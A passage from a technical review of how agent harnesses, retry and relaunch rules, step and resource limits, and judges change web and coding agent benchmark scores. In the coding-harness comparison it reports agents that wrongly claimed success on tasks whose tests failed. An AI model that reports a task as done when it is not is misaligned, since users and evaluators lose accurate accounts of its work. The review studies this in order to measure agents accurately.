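Miyai and colleagues had trouble connecting other agents to WebChoreArena. They could not test OpenAI's Operator because it failed to establish a secure connection to the test websites. They left out Browser Use, a popular open-source harness, because they found its output format difficult to control, although its answers also often contained real errors. ReasonerAgent, another open-source harness, did run, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it solved none of the 20 forum tasks and only 1 of the 28 code-hosting tasks. With the BrowserGym harness, the same model solved 6 of the forum tasks and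 11 of the code-hosting tasks. Miyai and colleagues do not blame the adapter for this, and ReasonerAgent may be poor at such tasks. But a score near zero from a capable model is a good reason to read some of the runs before publishing the result.

### Models trained on one action format

Developers often train models on recordings of agents at work or by letting the models practise inside a harness. Evidence from 2026 suggests that models trained this way, at least small ones, learn the harness's action format along with the task.

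*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) reports the clearest experiment. Mu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, on three families of web tasks from MiniWoB++, an extended version of MiniWoB. The prompt lists every possible action with a short code, and the model replies with one of the codes. After training, the model solved 85.0 percent of tasks not used in training. Mu and colleagues then changed the presentation without changing the tasks, the available actions or the best action at any step.

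| Presentation | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| As in training | 85.0 |
| Actions shown as a list | 86.0 |
| Action codes reassigned, three ways | 57.1, 67.6, 68.2 |
| Parts of the observation in reverse order | 19.2 |

The prompt still stated what each code meant, so a model that relied on those definitions would have performed just as well after the codes changed. The trained model had evidently learned to associate certain codes with certain situations. The size of the effect is hard to predict. Turning the menu into a list did no harm, but reversing the order of the fields made most runs fail.

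Mu and colleagues explain such results with a simple equation:

J(θ, I) = C(I) − M(θ, I)

J is the return that a model with weights θ earns in interface I, measured as success minus a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The ceiling, C, is the best return any model could earn in that interface. The mismatch, M, is the return this model loses because its choices differ from the best ones. It grows with the size of each difference and with how often the model reaches the situations where they occur. Reversing the fields left the ceiling at about 0.44 but raised the mismatch from 0.015 to 0.484, so the return fell from 0.423 to −0.046.

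Mu and colleagues added an action that performs two clicks at once. It raised the ceiling slightly, but the trained model did worse because it had not been trained with the new action. After further training with the double click, the model beat both its old score and a copy given the same amount of extra training on single clicks. The researchers also studied nine harness changes that had lowered a trained model's return. The seven that raised the ceiling all beat the original after further training, while the two that lowered it brought no gain. In a comparison that uses a fixed model, a low score in a new harness can therefore reflect unfamiliarity rather than a poor design.

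Studies of coding agents suggest the same, although whole harnesses differ in much more than action format. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a model that its developers fine-tuned on example runs while also adjusting its harness. The model solved 35.0 percent of SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks, in that harness and 24.7 percent in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness made by others. Many of its failed runs in mini-SWE-agent produced no patch for the judge to test (155 runs, compared with 64 in its own harness).

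Skills can partly carry over between harnesses. In *Harness-S* (2026), training that drew on several related harnesses worked better for Qwen3.5-4B than other training methods. The model kept this advantage in Claude Code and OpenClaw, which were not used in training, but it scored lower there than in the harness where it had trained.

Large commercial models also differ in which tools suit them. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that GPT models tend to edit code with a command called `apply_patch`, which has its own format. Grok-4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, but better when they split it into separate tools with the same functions. They regard these tendencies as a by-product of training. Their own harness is the same for all models except for small adjustments for each model family.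 It matched or exceeded the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. This suggests that a common harness need not put models at a serious disadvantage if it is adjusted for these tendencies, although the adjustments mean that the harness is no longer strictly the same for every model.

The strongest models may be able to manage with unfamiliar tools. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's result on 45 hard coding tasks changed by at most one task, evidently because it found other ways to make the same edits. But they didn't test a new format for the tools that remained.

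Kerboua and colleagues configured GenericAgent to require every model to click by identifier. A web agent model trained mainly to click at screen coordinates could do badly in that setup and still be good at using websites. A second run with coordinate actions, on the same tasks and with the same judge, would show whether the action format caused the poor result.

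## Errors, retries and when a run stops

Even a capable agent makes mistakes, and sometimes the website or the model service breaks down. Harnesses handle these problems differently, so the same model can recover in one harness and fail in another. The table lists four kinds of failure, with examples from the order task.

| Failure | Example | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable reply | The model writes "I'll open the account page" but gives no action | Ask again, use up a step or end the run |
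| Rejected action | The model clicks "My Account" while a cookie banner covers it | Return the error, hide it or end the run after several errors |
| Loop | The model keeps clicking "Next" on the last page of orders | Warn the model, roll back, end the run or let it continue |
| Crash | The shop's server or the model service stops responding | Restart the task, leave it out or score it as zero |

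### Unreadable replies

When GenericAgent cannot parse a reply, it prompts the model again. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues give the model four attempts and count the task as failed if none can be parsed. The retries happen before GenericAgent passes an action to BrowserGym, so they use time and tokens but no steps.

Other harnesses are stricter. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a framework for testing web search, first tries to repair a malformed action. If that fails, the reply uses up one of the run's ordinary steps. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes a rule in WebArena's agent that ends the run after three invalid actions in a row.

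A single retry can change a score substantially. Suppose a run needs 15 steps and the harness ends it at the first step without a readable reply. If 10 percent of Model A's replies are unreadable, its chance of getting through the run with no retry is 0.9¹⁵, or 20.6 percent. With one retry, a step fails only if two replies in a row are unreadable. The chance of that is 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), so the chance of getting through the run rises to 0.99¹⁵, or 86.0 percent. For Model B, whose replies are unreadable 1 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 86.0 percent with no retry and 99.9 percent with one.

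| Attempts per step | Model A gets through (%) | Model B gets through (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no retry) | 20.6 | 86.0 |
| 2 (one retry) | 86.0 | 99.9 |
| 4 (as in GenericAgent) | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Allowing one retry cuts model B's lead from 65 points to 14, and allowing four attempts almost removes it. Retries can also reverse the ranking by success rate. If model A solves 60 percent of the runs it gets through and model B solves 50 percent, model B leads by 43 percent to 12 with no retry, but model A leads by 52 percent to 50 with one.

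The rates in this example are realistic for some models. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times on each of 150 function-calling tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, produced 130 malformed outputs in 1,500 calls (8.7 percent). The larger Llama 3.3 70B produced 20 (1.3 percent), and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 2 (0.1 percent). Retries therefore matter most when a comparison includes small models.

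The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that a second attempt is independent of the first. Chen and colleagues used temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, and only one of the 150 tasks switched between right and wrong for Llama 3.1 8B, so the same tasks probably produced malformed output every time. Sending such a model the same prompt again would rarely help, so a useful retry has to add the error message or allow some randomness.

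A reply can also be unusable because it is too long. Many harnesses cap the length of a single reply, and the cap can cut a model off in the middle of its reasoning. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on 447 software-repair tasks, Claude Code prompted the model to continue after almost every cut. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs ended with a cut-off reply; 33 of those runs failed. OpenCode's success rate was 8 to 9 points below those of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent.

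The missing request to continue may have caused these failures, but a follow-up test did not clearly confirm it. Liu and Han took 41 tasks on which OpenCode had failed in this way and ran them twice more with Claude Code's request and twice without it. The success rate was 63.4 percent with the request and 58.5 percent without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.29). Whether a reply hits the cap varies from run to run, so many of the tasks succeeded when rerun, even without the request.

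### Actions the page rejects

In the BrowserGym paper's Google search example, a menu of suggestions covers the "Google Search" button, so the agent's click raises a Playwright error. The run continues, and BrowserGym puts the error message in the `last_action_error` field of the next observation. If the harness includes this field in the prompt, the model can see why the click failed. It might press Enter instead, or close the menu and click again.

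A failed click still uses up a step. If a custom harness omits the error field, the model has to infer from the page alone that the click had no effect.

Some harnesses accidentally hide errors from the agent. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found that when a tool call failed in EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office-software tasks, the harness logged the full error but gave the model an empty result. Khurdi checked 76 places in the harness and the study's own code where a program could catch, retry or drop an error, and found none that showed the agent a tool error as an error.

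BrowserGym's error field gives the model no message when a click runs normally but has no effect. The harness in *Avenir-Web* (2026) compares the page before and after each action, and marks a click or typing action as failed if nothing has changed. This failure mark could mislead the model when a page is just slow to respond.

The harness can also carry out a correct request wrongly. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents use computers, found that one harness for Gemini turned a request to scroll down by five wheel clicks into a scroll up by 600. It also typed the words "Page Down" as text instead of pressing the key. A model in this harness gets no error message when the page ends up in an unexpected place, and it may waste several steps trying to correct its position.

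### Loops and rollback

Agents often repeat an action that isn't working. In *BrowserForge* (2026), which ran web agents in many browsers in parallel, 29 percent of runs fell into a loop of clicking the same spot with no effect. Another 22 percent kept going back to earlier pages, and 20 percent ended in a long series of scrolls.

WebArena's agent ends the run if the model repeats an action more than three times on the same observation. According to *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, about 21 percent of this agent's actions were repeats, so the rule could apply often. Ending the run saves money, but it also removes any chance that the model will correct itself on its next turn. Yuj, the coding harness in Lewis's experiment, instead warns the model and lets it continue.

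*Mingbird* (2026), a harness for small open models, interrupts loops and checks that the work is complete before it lets the model finish. It refuses if, for example, a required file is missing or a test fails. Of the test cases run in Mingbird, 40 included at least one refusal, 34 an interrupted loop and only 3 a parsing error, so retrying unreadable replies was a minor part of what the harness did.

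A harness can also roll the agent back to an earlier point. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this requires tools whose state the harness can restore. Returning to the previous web page, for example, does not cancel an order or recall an email.

*AEROS* (2026) tested retries and recovery in software for controlling robots. The researchers made one operation fail half the time and ran 100 trials of each version of the software. The success rate was 49 percent with no retry and 79 percent with one. It reached 100 percent when the software also reset the robot's state after a failed retry and let the agent plan again. These failures were artificial and mostly random. A web agent that misunderstands a page would probably gain less from retries, because it is likely to make the same mistake again.

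### Crashes and relaunches

AgentLab automatically relaunches a task up to three times if the run breaks down, but not if it ends with a wrong answer. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues added this because servers stop responding, software libraries have rare bugs and model services limit how many requests they accept.

Restarting a run after a crash is fair if the agent did not cause it, because the agent never got a full attempt. If the harness also restarts runs in which the agent gave a wrong answer or got stuck, the agent gets extra attempts. An agent that solves a task 30 percent of the time has a 76 percent chance of solving it at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.7⁴). The resulting score is not comparable with another agent's score from single attempts.

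After any error, EnterpriseOps-Gym's harness ran the whole task again, up to five times, and kept the last result. Khurdi calls this hidden resampling and changed the limit to one attempt. Khurdi kept a different retry, which repeats a failed model call up to three times within a run. One run still produces one result, and if all three calls fail, the harness records an error.

Some crashes are partly the agent's fault, such as when it opens so many tabs that the browser runs out of memory. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage servers and networks, restarts a task only if it fails during setup. Once the agent starts work, the benchmark scores the result, including any damage, so that "an agent cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment".

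A relaunched web task also needs a website without changes left over from the crashed run. If that run had posted a comment on WebArena's forum, the comment would still be there unless the evaluator had reset the site.

Evaluators follow quite different rules for runs that break down.

- Liu and Han leave runs lost to infrastructure faults out of the total.
- *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) scores sandbox crashes and timeouts of the model service as zero.
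- *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark of agents that search personal files, restarts runs that end in unreadable output, an empty answer or a timeout.

If 10 of 100 runs crash and the agent solves 36 of the other 90, its success rate is 36 percent when the crashes count as failures and 40 percent when the evaluator leaves them out. Restarting the 10 crashed tasks should also give about 40 percent, unless they are unusually hard. They may well be, because long runs have more time to crash, and in that case leaving them out makes the agent look better than it is.

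Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70 percent of those 477 would score 67 percent if the missing 23 counted as failures.

### Unequal step and time limits

BrowserGym suggests a limit of 10 steps for MiniWoB, 30 for WebArena and 50 for the two harder levels of WorkArena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in GenericAgent used an average of 6.8 steps per task on WebArena. On the middle level of WorkArena it used 33.8, so a lower limit there would have cut off many runs. *BrowserForge* calls its own step limit a partly artificial source of failure because the limit stopped some agents that were still making plausible progress.

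Equal step limits favour harnesses that allow several actions per step, such as Miyai and colleagues' BrowserGym harness, over those that allow only one, such as AgentOccam. A task that needs 40 browser actions cannot be finished within 30 steps at one action per step, but takes only 20 steps at two. *cua-speedrun* found that a harness for Qwen3.5 carried out only the first tool call in each reply and silently dropped the others, which limited the model to one action per step even when it had planned several.

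Helper agents also make steps harder to count. Liu and Han set the same limit of 300 steps in three coding harnesses, but the limit covered only the main conversation. It did not count model calls by any helper agents that the main agent started.

Time limits introduce another difference, because their effect depends on the speed of the model service and the harness. When Liu and Han ran the Qwen models on their own servers, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other harnesses, so they generally gave Claude Code twice as much time. The gap was much larger on the 45 hardest tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, where the limits were 5,760 seconds for OpenCode and 36,000 for Claude Code. Over two rounds, 12 OpenCode runs hit their limit. Giving OpenCode the same limit as Claude Code eliminated these timeouts but barely changed its score, which rose from 31 to 32 of 89 tasks.

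A timeout can also come from a fault in the adapter rather than a slow agent. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reviewed four tasks from the benchmark GAIA2 on which every run timed out. Their adapter never triggered the events the judge was waiting for, so no agent could have finished.

### Three coding harnesses on the same 50 tasks

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested how much these differences matter when the model stays the same. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source coding harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work with automatic tests. Every run had a 900-second time limit and nearly the same system prompt. Goose and OpenHands-SDK also had a limit of 40 turns, but OpenCode had no setting for one. They ran each combination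 of model, harness and task once and counted infrastructure failures as unsolved tasks.

| Harness | Qwen, success rate (%) | MiniMax, success rate (%) | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 38 | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 46 | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 46 | 841,000 | 843,000 |

The choice of harness changed the success rate by at most 2 points for Qwen and 8 for MiniMax. The 8-point gap is only four tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 18 points. Qwen scored higher than MiniMax in all three harnesses, by 10 points in Goose and 4 in each of the other two.

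Token use differed far more. Vats and Golev divided each combination's total tokens, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks it solved. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. OpenCode's runs averaged 22 to 27 turns and Goose's 18 to 25, so most of the difference comes from tokens per turn. OpenCode also averaged about two turns per task in which the agent neither edited a file nor ran a new command, roughly ten times as many as Goose.

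The factor of 40 may be too high. The published figures imply that Goose used only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which is surprisingly few for a harness that loads a list of the project's files into the prompt. Vats and Golev relied on each harness's own token count, and Goose's may leave out text that the other two include. They mention differences in how the harnesses count tokens as one possible cause of the gap, but consider the gap robust.

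They also sorted the unsuccessful runs by how they ended.

| Harness and model | Stopped without claiming success | Claimed success but failed the tests | Out of time | Out of turns | Harness or setup error | Infrastructure error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 20 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Goose, MiniMax | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
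| OpenHands-SDK, Qwen | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenHands-SDK, MiniMax | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

A few of these runs had in fact passed the tests, because the classification puts errors and timeouts ahead of success.

The two models failed in similar ways when they shared a harness. In Goose and OpenCode, most unsuccessful runs simply stopped, while in OpenHands-SDK the agent more often wrongly claimed success or ran out of turns. The model also made some difference, since in Goose MiniMax ran out of turns eight times and Qwen once.

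Part of this pattern comes from how the harnesses end a run. OpenCode had no turn limit, so its runs could not exceed one. A run counts as a wrong claim of success only if the agent called a finish function. If agents in Goose and OpenCode usually end a run without such a call, the column for wrong claims will show zero however often the model wrongly treats the task as done. Vats and Golev conclude that a user can trust OpenCode when it reports success, but the zeros are weak evidence for this.

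### Memory and processor limits

A score can also change when the model, harness and tasks all stay the same. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Gian Segato describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model under six resource settings. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The settings ranged from shutting down a task's container as soon as it used more than that amount to having no limit at all.

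The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than at the strictest setting (p < 0.01). Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent of tasks to 0.5 percent, but this explains only part of the improvement. With three times the recommended resources, errors had already dropped to 2.1 percent, but the success rate had changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

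Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4. The extra memory let the agent install large packages and run demanding tests, which made some tasks easier. On one statistics task, some models start by installing the usual data-science libraries, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the calculation with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another. It also makes relaunches harder to judge, because restarting after a memory crash may give another attempt to an agent that chose a wasteful method.

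The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that the success rate was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Success rates also seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model service is slower when it is busy, but Anthropic did not measure this. It advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

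Terminal-Bench 4.0 used the same method to choose its limits and gives every task eight hours. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic tested only coding tasks, but browsers need a lot of memory too. AgentLab can run up to 20 web tasks at once on a laptop, and a machine short of memory could slow or crash pages for reasons unrelated to the model.

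## How success is judged

The benchmark normally supplies the judge that decides whether an agent succeeded, but harnesses differ in when they call the judge and what they pass to it. Some replace it with their own. Two harnesses can therefore report different success rates even if their agents do equally well.

### Where the judge sits

BrowserGym runs a validation method named `validate()` after each action. The method has access to the open page and the full chat, and it can also look for new entries in the site's database. It can return a chat message, so a task can simulate a user who replies. In an example from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, the task asks for the year of Einstein's birth. The run ends with the agent's first message, and the agent succeeds if that message contains "1879".

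A custom harness may call the judge only once, at the end of the run, which matters when an agent completes the task and then undoes it. Suppose an agent adds the right lamp to a wish list, doesn't notice that it worked, and removes the lamp with a second click. A judge that checks the list after every action can record a success and stop the run after the first click, but one that checks only at the end finds an empty list. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed runs on 165 WebArena tasks by hand, and their list of failure types includes runs that reach the required state but then spoil it or never stop properly.

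Other judges work from a log. *WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) is a repaired version of WebArena that scores each run from two saved files: the agent's answer and a record of the traffic between the browser and the website. The websites don't have to be running during scoring, so researchers can rescore old runs whenever the judge changes.

Some teams use their own judge. *Surfer 2* (2025) presents a custom agent tested on WebArena's 812 tasks. Its evaluation could check the final address and page, and it also had five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on whether the agent's output was correct. A WebArena score from this setup differs from a BrowserGym score in its judge as well as its harness.

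### WebArena's checks and the order task

WebArena has three kinds of check, which Miyai and colleagues also use in WebChoreArena. The first, `string_match`, compares the agent's answer with a stored one according to one of three rules:

- `exact_match` requires the two texts to be identical.
- `must_include` requires the stored answer to appear somewhere in the agent's answer.
- `fuzzy_match` asks a language model whether the two answers mean the same thing.

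The stored answer in the order task is "$84.20". The first two rules treat possible replies as follows.

| Agent's reply | `exact_match` | `must_include` | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $84.20 | pass | pass | yes |
| The total of order 412 is $84.20. | fail | pass | yes |
| 84.20 US dollars | fail | fail | yes |
| Either $84.20 or $79.20 | fail | pass | no |

Under `exact_match`, an agent that answers in a full sentence fails even if it found the right answer. Whether a model answers in sentences depends partly on the harness. AgentOccam's prompt has the model put its answer in the brackets of a `stop` action, with `stop [5h 47min]` as an example. The prompt in Miyai and colleagues' BrowserGym harness describes the model as an assistant chatting with a user, which encourages full-sentence answers.

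The effect can shift a score by several percentage points. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks use `exact_match` without specifying a format, and a model finds the right answer to 18 of them in either harness. If the chat-style prompt leads it to put a third of those answers in sentences, it fails 6 more tasks and its score drops by 6 percentage points. The model would score higher in a harness that asks for brief answers, even though it is no better at using websites there.

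WebChoreArena (Miyai et al.) reduces this problem by stating the answer format in the task itself, with instructions such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words." The model gets this instruction in any harness that passes on the task's full wording.

Tasks that cannot be done raise a similar problem. WebArena's conventional answer to them is "N/A". AgentOccam prompts the model to give this answer, along with its reasons and any relevant information it has found. The BrowserGym harness has a separate action, `report_infeasible`, which the adapter must translate into something the judge accepts. Without either the instruction or the action, an agent could correctly reply that an order doesn't exist and still fail. AgentOccam's instruction could also let an agent pass after wrongly giving up, because `must_include` is satisfied if the information the agent lists includes the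 right figure.

The second kind of check, `url_match`, compares the final page's address with a stored one. This works for a task such as opening a particular page, but reaching a page is often much easier than using it. The percentages below, from Miyai and colleagues, show how often agents in the BrowserGym harness visited the page they needed for a WebChoreArena task and how often they solved the task.

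| Site | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached page | GPT-5, reached page | Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved | GPT-5, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 84.2 | 83.2 | 31.6 | 43.6 |
| Store back office | 73.5 | 73.5 | 43.9 | 61.4 |
| Forum | 89.5 | 82.9 | 34.1 | 44.0 |
| Code hosting | 77.1 | 73.0 | 37.0 | 48.8 |

GPT-5 solved more tasks than Gemini on all four sites, even though Gemini reached the right page at least as often on each. A judge that checked only page addresses would have ranked Gemini above GPT-5.

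The third kind of check, `program_html`, reads chosen elements of a page after the agent has finished and compares them with the expected content. If the task is to change a user's biography, for example, the judge can open the profile and read the new text. The wording of the agent's final message doesn't matter, so this check is less sensitive to the prompt. But it depends on the state the agent leaves the page in, so an agent that sends an email when asked to draft it fails.

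More specific rules can avoid some of these errors. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web-agent benchmark, has separate rules for numbers, ordered lists and unordered lists. Its `must_exclude` rule could also reject the reply "Either $84.20 or $79.20" if the task's author had listed $79.20 as a figure to exclude. Programmed rules cover 229 of 231 goals, and a language model judges the tasks that are too subjective for them.

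### Which errors can change a ranking

Some judging errors lower every score by a similar proportion, while others affect one harness more. Let s be the share of runs that really succeed, m the share of successful runs that the judge rejects, and f the share of failed runs that it accepts. The reported success rate is then

reported rate = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

Suppose a judge rejects a fraction m of successes and accepts a fraction f of failures. If m and f are the same for two harnesses, the reported gap between their success rates is the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). The judge's errors shrink the gap but don't change the order as long as m + f is less than 1. For example, if the true success rates are 60 and 50 percent, and the judge rejects 20 percent of successes and accepts 5 percent of failures, the reported rates are 50 and 42.5 percent.

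Now suppose the weaker harness prompts for short answers, and the judge rejects only 2 percent of its successes. Its reported rate rises to 51.5 percent, above the better harness's 50 percent. Extra runs would not correct this, because the same errors would recur.

Gan and colleagues' review gives some idea of how much m varies in practice. They ran GPT-5.5 on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite in four settings. All four had a memory aid that compared each action's result with the intended one and updated a set of notes. Two also provided a written guide to a task's steps when one was available. The step budget was 15 or 25. After WebArena's judge scored the runs, reviewers checked the site's state, the screenshots and the final answer for every run it had marked as failed.

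| Setting | Accepted by the judge | Successes after review | Successes missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid, 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 9 (15.5%) |
| Memory aid and guides, 15 steps | 49 | 61 | 12 (19.7%) |
| Memory aid, 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 14 (24.6%) |
| Memory aid and guides, 25 steps | 51 | 63 | 12 (19.0%) |

The judge missed about a sixth to a quarter of the successes. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format, changes to the site that the final check did not detect, and good results followed by an invalid stop action. In one run, the agent worked out a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes by its fourth step, but then wrote its final action in a form the harness could not execute. A harness that repaired malformed actions might have delivered that answer.

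These errors change how the settings compare. At 15 steps, the guides made no difference by the judge's count, but the agent completed three more tasks with them by the reviewers' count. Without the guides, the agent seems to complete six fewer tasks at the higher step budget by the judge's count, but only one fewer by the reviewers'. The four settings keep the same order, apart from the tie at 15 steps, but a reader of the original scores might have concluded that longer runs made the agent clearly worse.

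The evidence that the miss rate m differs between the settings is weak. The gap between the lowest and highest rates, 15.5 and 24.6 percent, is only about 1.2 times its standard error, and each task ran once per setting. Gan and colleagues also reviewed only the failed runs, so any runs that the judge wrongly accepted still count as successes. However, their four settings share the same model, memory aid and way of stopping, so two unrelated harnesses could differ more.

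According to Gan and colleagues, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a study of automatic judges for web agents, also found that rule-based judges can underreport success.

### Faulty tasks in WebArena

Miyai and colleagues audited WebArena to find the highest score an agent could reach. They left out the map site, which had stopped working properly, and ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their BrowserGym harness on the other 684 tasks. All three models failed on the same 229 tasks. The researchers read through these and found that about 134 were faulty, which is 58.5 percent of the 229 and about 20 percent of the 684.

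Of the faulty tasks, 75 had annotation errors, either an ambiguous instruction or a wrong stored answer. One task asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. According to the stored answer, the site cannot sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent that bought a product with a 100 percent rating therefore failed.

The other 59 had evaluation problems. Typically, they used `exact_match` without telling the agent to return only the answer, or `fuzzy_match` without specifying an answer format, so even the language model rejected good answers over superficial differences.

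The two groups affect a comparison of harnesses differently. If the stored answer is wrong, a good agent will usually fail the task in any harness, so these tasks mostly lower all scores. If the task does not state the answer format, a harness can score higher because its prompt happens to produce the expected form. This could give one harness an advantage on up to 59 of the 684 tasks, or almost 9 percent, although agents may fail many of them in every harness.

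Miyai and colleagues conclude that WebArena scores level off at around 80 percent. That ceiling is specific to their setup, because they audited only tasks that all three of their models failed in one harness. An agent with terser answers might pass some of the 59 tasks. The audit could also have missed faulty tasks among those that at least one model passed, including any that the judge passed by mistake.

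The faults matter more as models improve. An agent that solves 20 percent of the tasks would fail most of the faulty ones even without the faults, but faulty tasks make up most of the remaining failures for an agent near the highest achievable score. Miyai and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 differed only slightly on WebArena but clearly on WebChoreArena. They attribute this partly to WebArena's ambiguous tasks. WebChoreArena is also harder, which by itself leaves more room for strong models to differ.

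### WebArena Verified

El Hattami and colleagues audited all 812 WebArena tasks, corrected faulty evaluations and clarified ambiguous instructions. They also replaced the checks themselves.

An agent now has to return its answer as structured data in JSON, a common text format. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, part of the project's documentation, lists the required fields, which cover the kind of task the agent did (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page), whether it succeeded, and any data it found. The judge doesn't use a language model. It converts dates, currencies and other common data types to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month.

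Tasks can also specify which details the answer needs. In one example from ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, the original task was to give the full address of all US international airports within 60 km of Niagara Falls. One agent on WebArena's leaderboard replied with a long sentence containing a street, town, county and postcode. The new version requires each airport's name, state and postcode. The sample answer in the new format lists two airports, so the old reply, which named only one, was incomplete as well as hard to compare.

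For tasks that involve reaching a page or changing a site, WebArena Verified checks the network log for particular requests instead of reading elements of the page, and combines the result with the agent's own statement of what it did. Under the original rules, an agent that misunderstood a request for information or ran out of steps could pass if it ended up on the right page. WebArena Verified fails the agent in both cases, so its repairs can lower a score as well as raise it.

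The changes reduced false negatives (successful runs that the judge rejects) by about 11 percent for the baseline agent that El Hattami and colleagues evaluated. A result for one agent cannot show whether the old checks favoured some harnesses over others.

The new format solves the problem of full-sentence answers only if the harness passes the format on to the model. An adapter that leaves it out could cause an agent to fail every task. The adapter also has to match the version of the benchmark. Two of the fields are `action` and `results` in the documentation for version 1.0.0, but `task_type` and `retrieved_data` on the *Welcome* page, whose sample output comes from version 2.0.0. The "Hard" subset also varies, with 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in the documentation. Each result file records the software version and checksums of the judge's code and the tasks, so researchers can at least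 confirm that they used the same ones.

The network check can favour harnesses that act through a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that writes a program to do the task through a site's API, an interface meant for other software, instead of clicking through its pages. When a person or a browser agent writes a forum post, the browser sends a form to the server, and the judge looks for that request and the server's response. Baya can create the same post with a different request, or outside the browser that the judge is recording. The post appears on the forum, but the check does not detect it. Browser agents avoid this error, so it could distort a comparison between them and Baya.

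The researchers therefore built a common judge for Baya and the browser agents. They kept WebArena's original checks of answers and page state, with the revised instructions from WebArena Verified. Where a task required a certain final address, they asked the agent to report something that appears only on that page. They also gave the browser agents credit for runs that passed WebArena Verified's own network check. This gave the browser agents a second way to pass that Baya lacked, so the rule could only favor them.

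They also excluded all tasks that span several sites, and 42 of the 623 single-site tasks that they still considered ambiguous or impossible after WebArena Verified's revisions. This left 581 tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) used WebArena Verified's own judge on 789 tasks, because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that could not be downloaded. Both papers draw on WebArena Verified, but their scores come from different sets of tasks and different judges.

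### Language models as judges

A language model can recognize correct answers in unexpected forms that fixed rules would reject. How much its mistakes matter depends on how many answers it judges. In WebChoreArena, only 24 of the 532 tasks use `fuzzy_match`, which has GPT-4o judge the answer. Miyai and colleagues checked its decisions on these tasks for three models and agreed with 70 of the 72. In both disagreements, the agent had used a common abbreviation of a product's official name. At that rate, the judge would average less than one mistake per run of the whole benchmark.

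*Surfer 2* uses a majority vote among five judges, which is meant to make the decision more reliable. If each judge were wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 0.9 percent of the time. But five copies of the same model tend to misjudge the same answers, and voting does not remove shared errors. Gan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that language-model judges can be inconsistent and favor their own output. A judge that favors answers from its own model family could change a ranking of models even when every agent uses the same harness.

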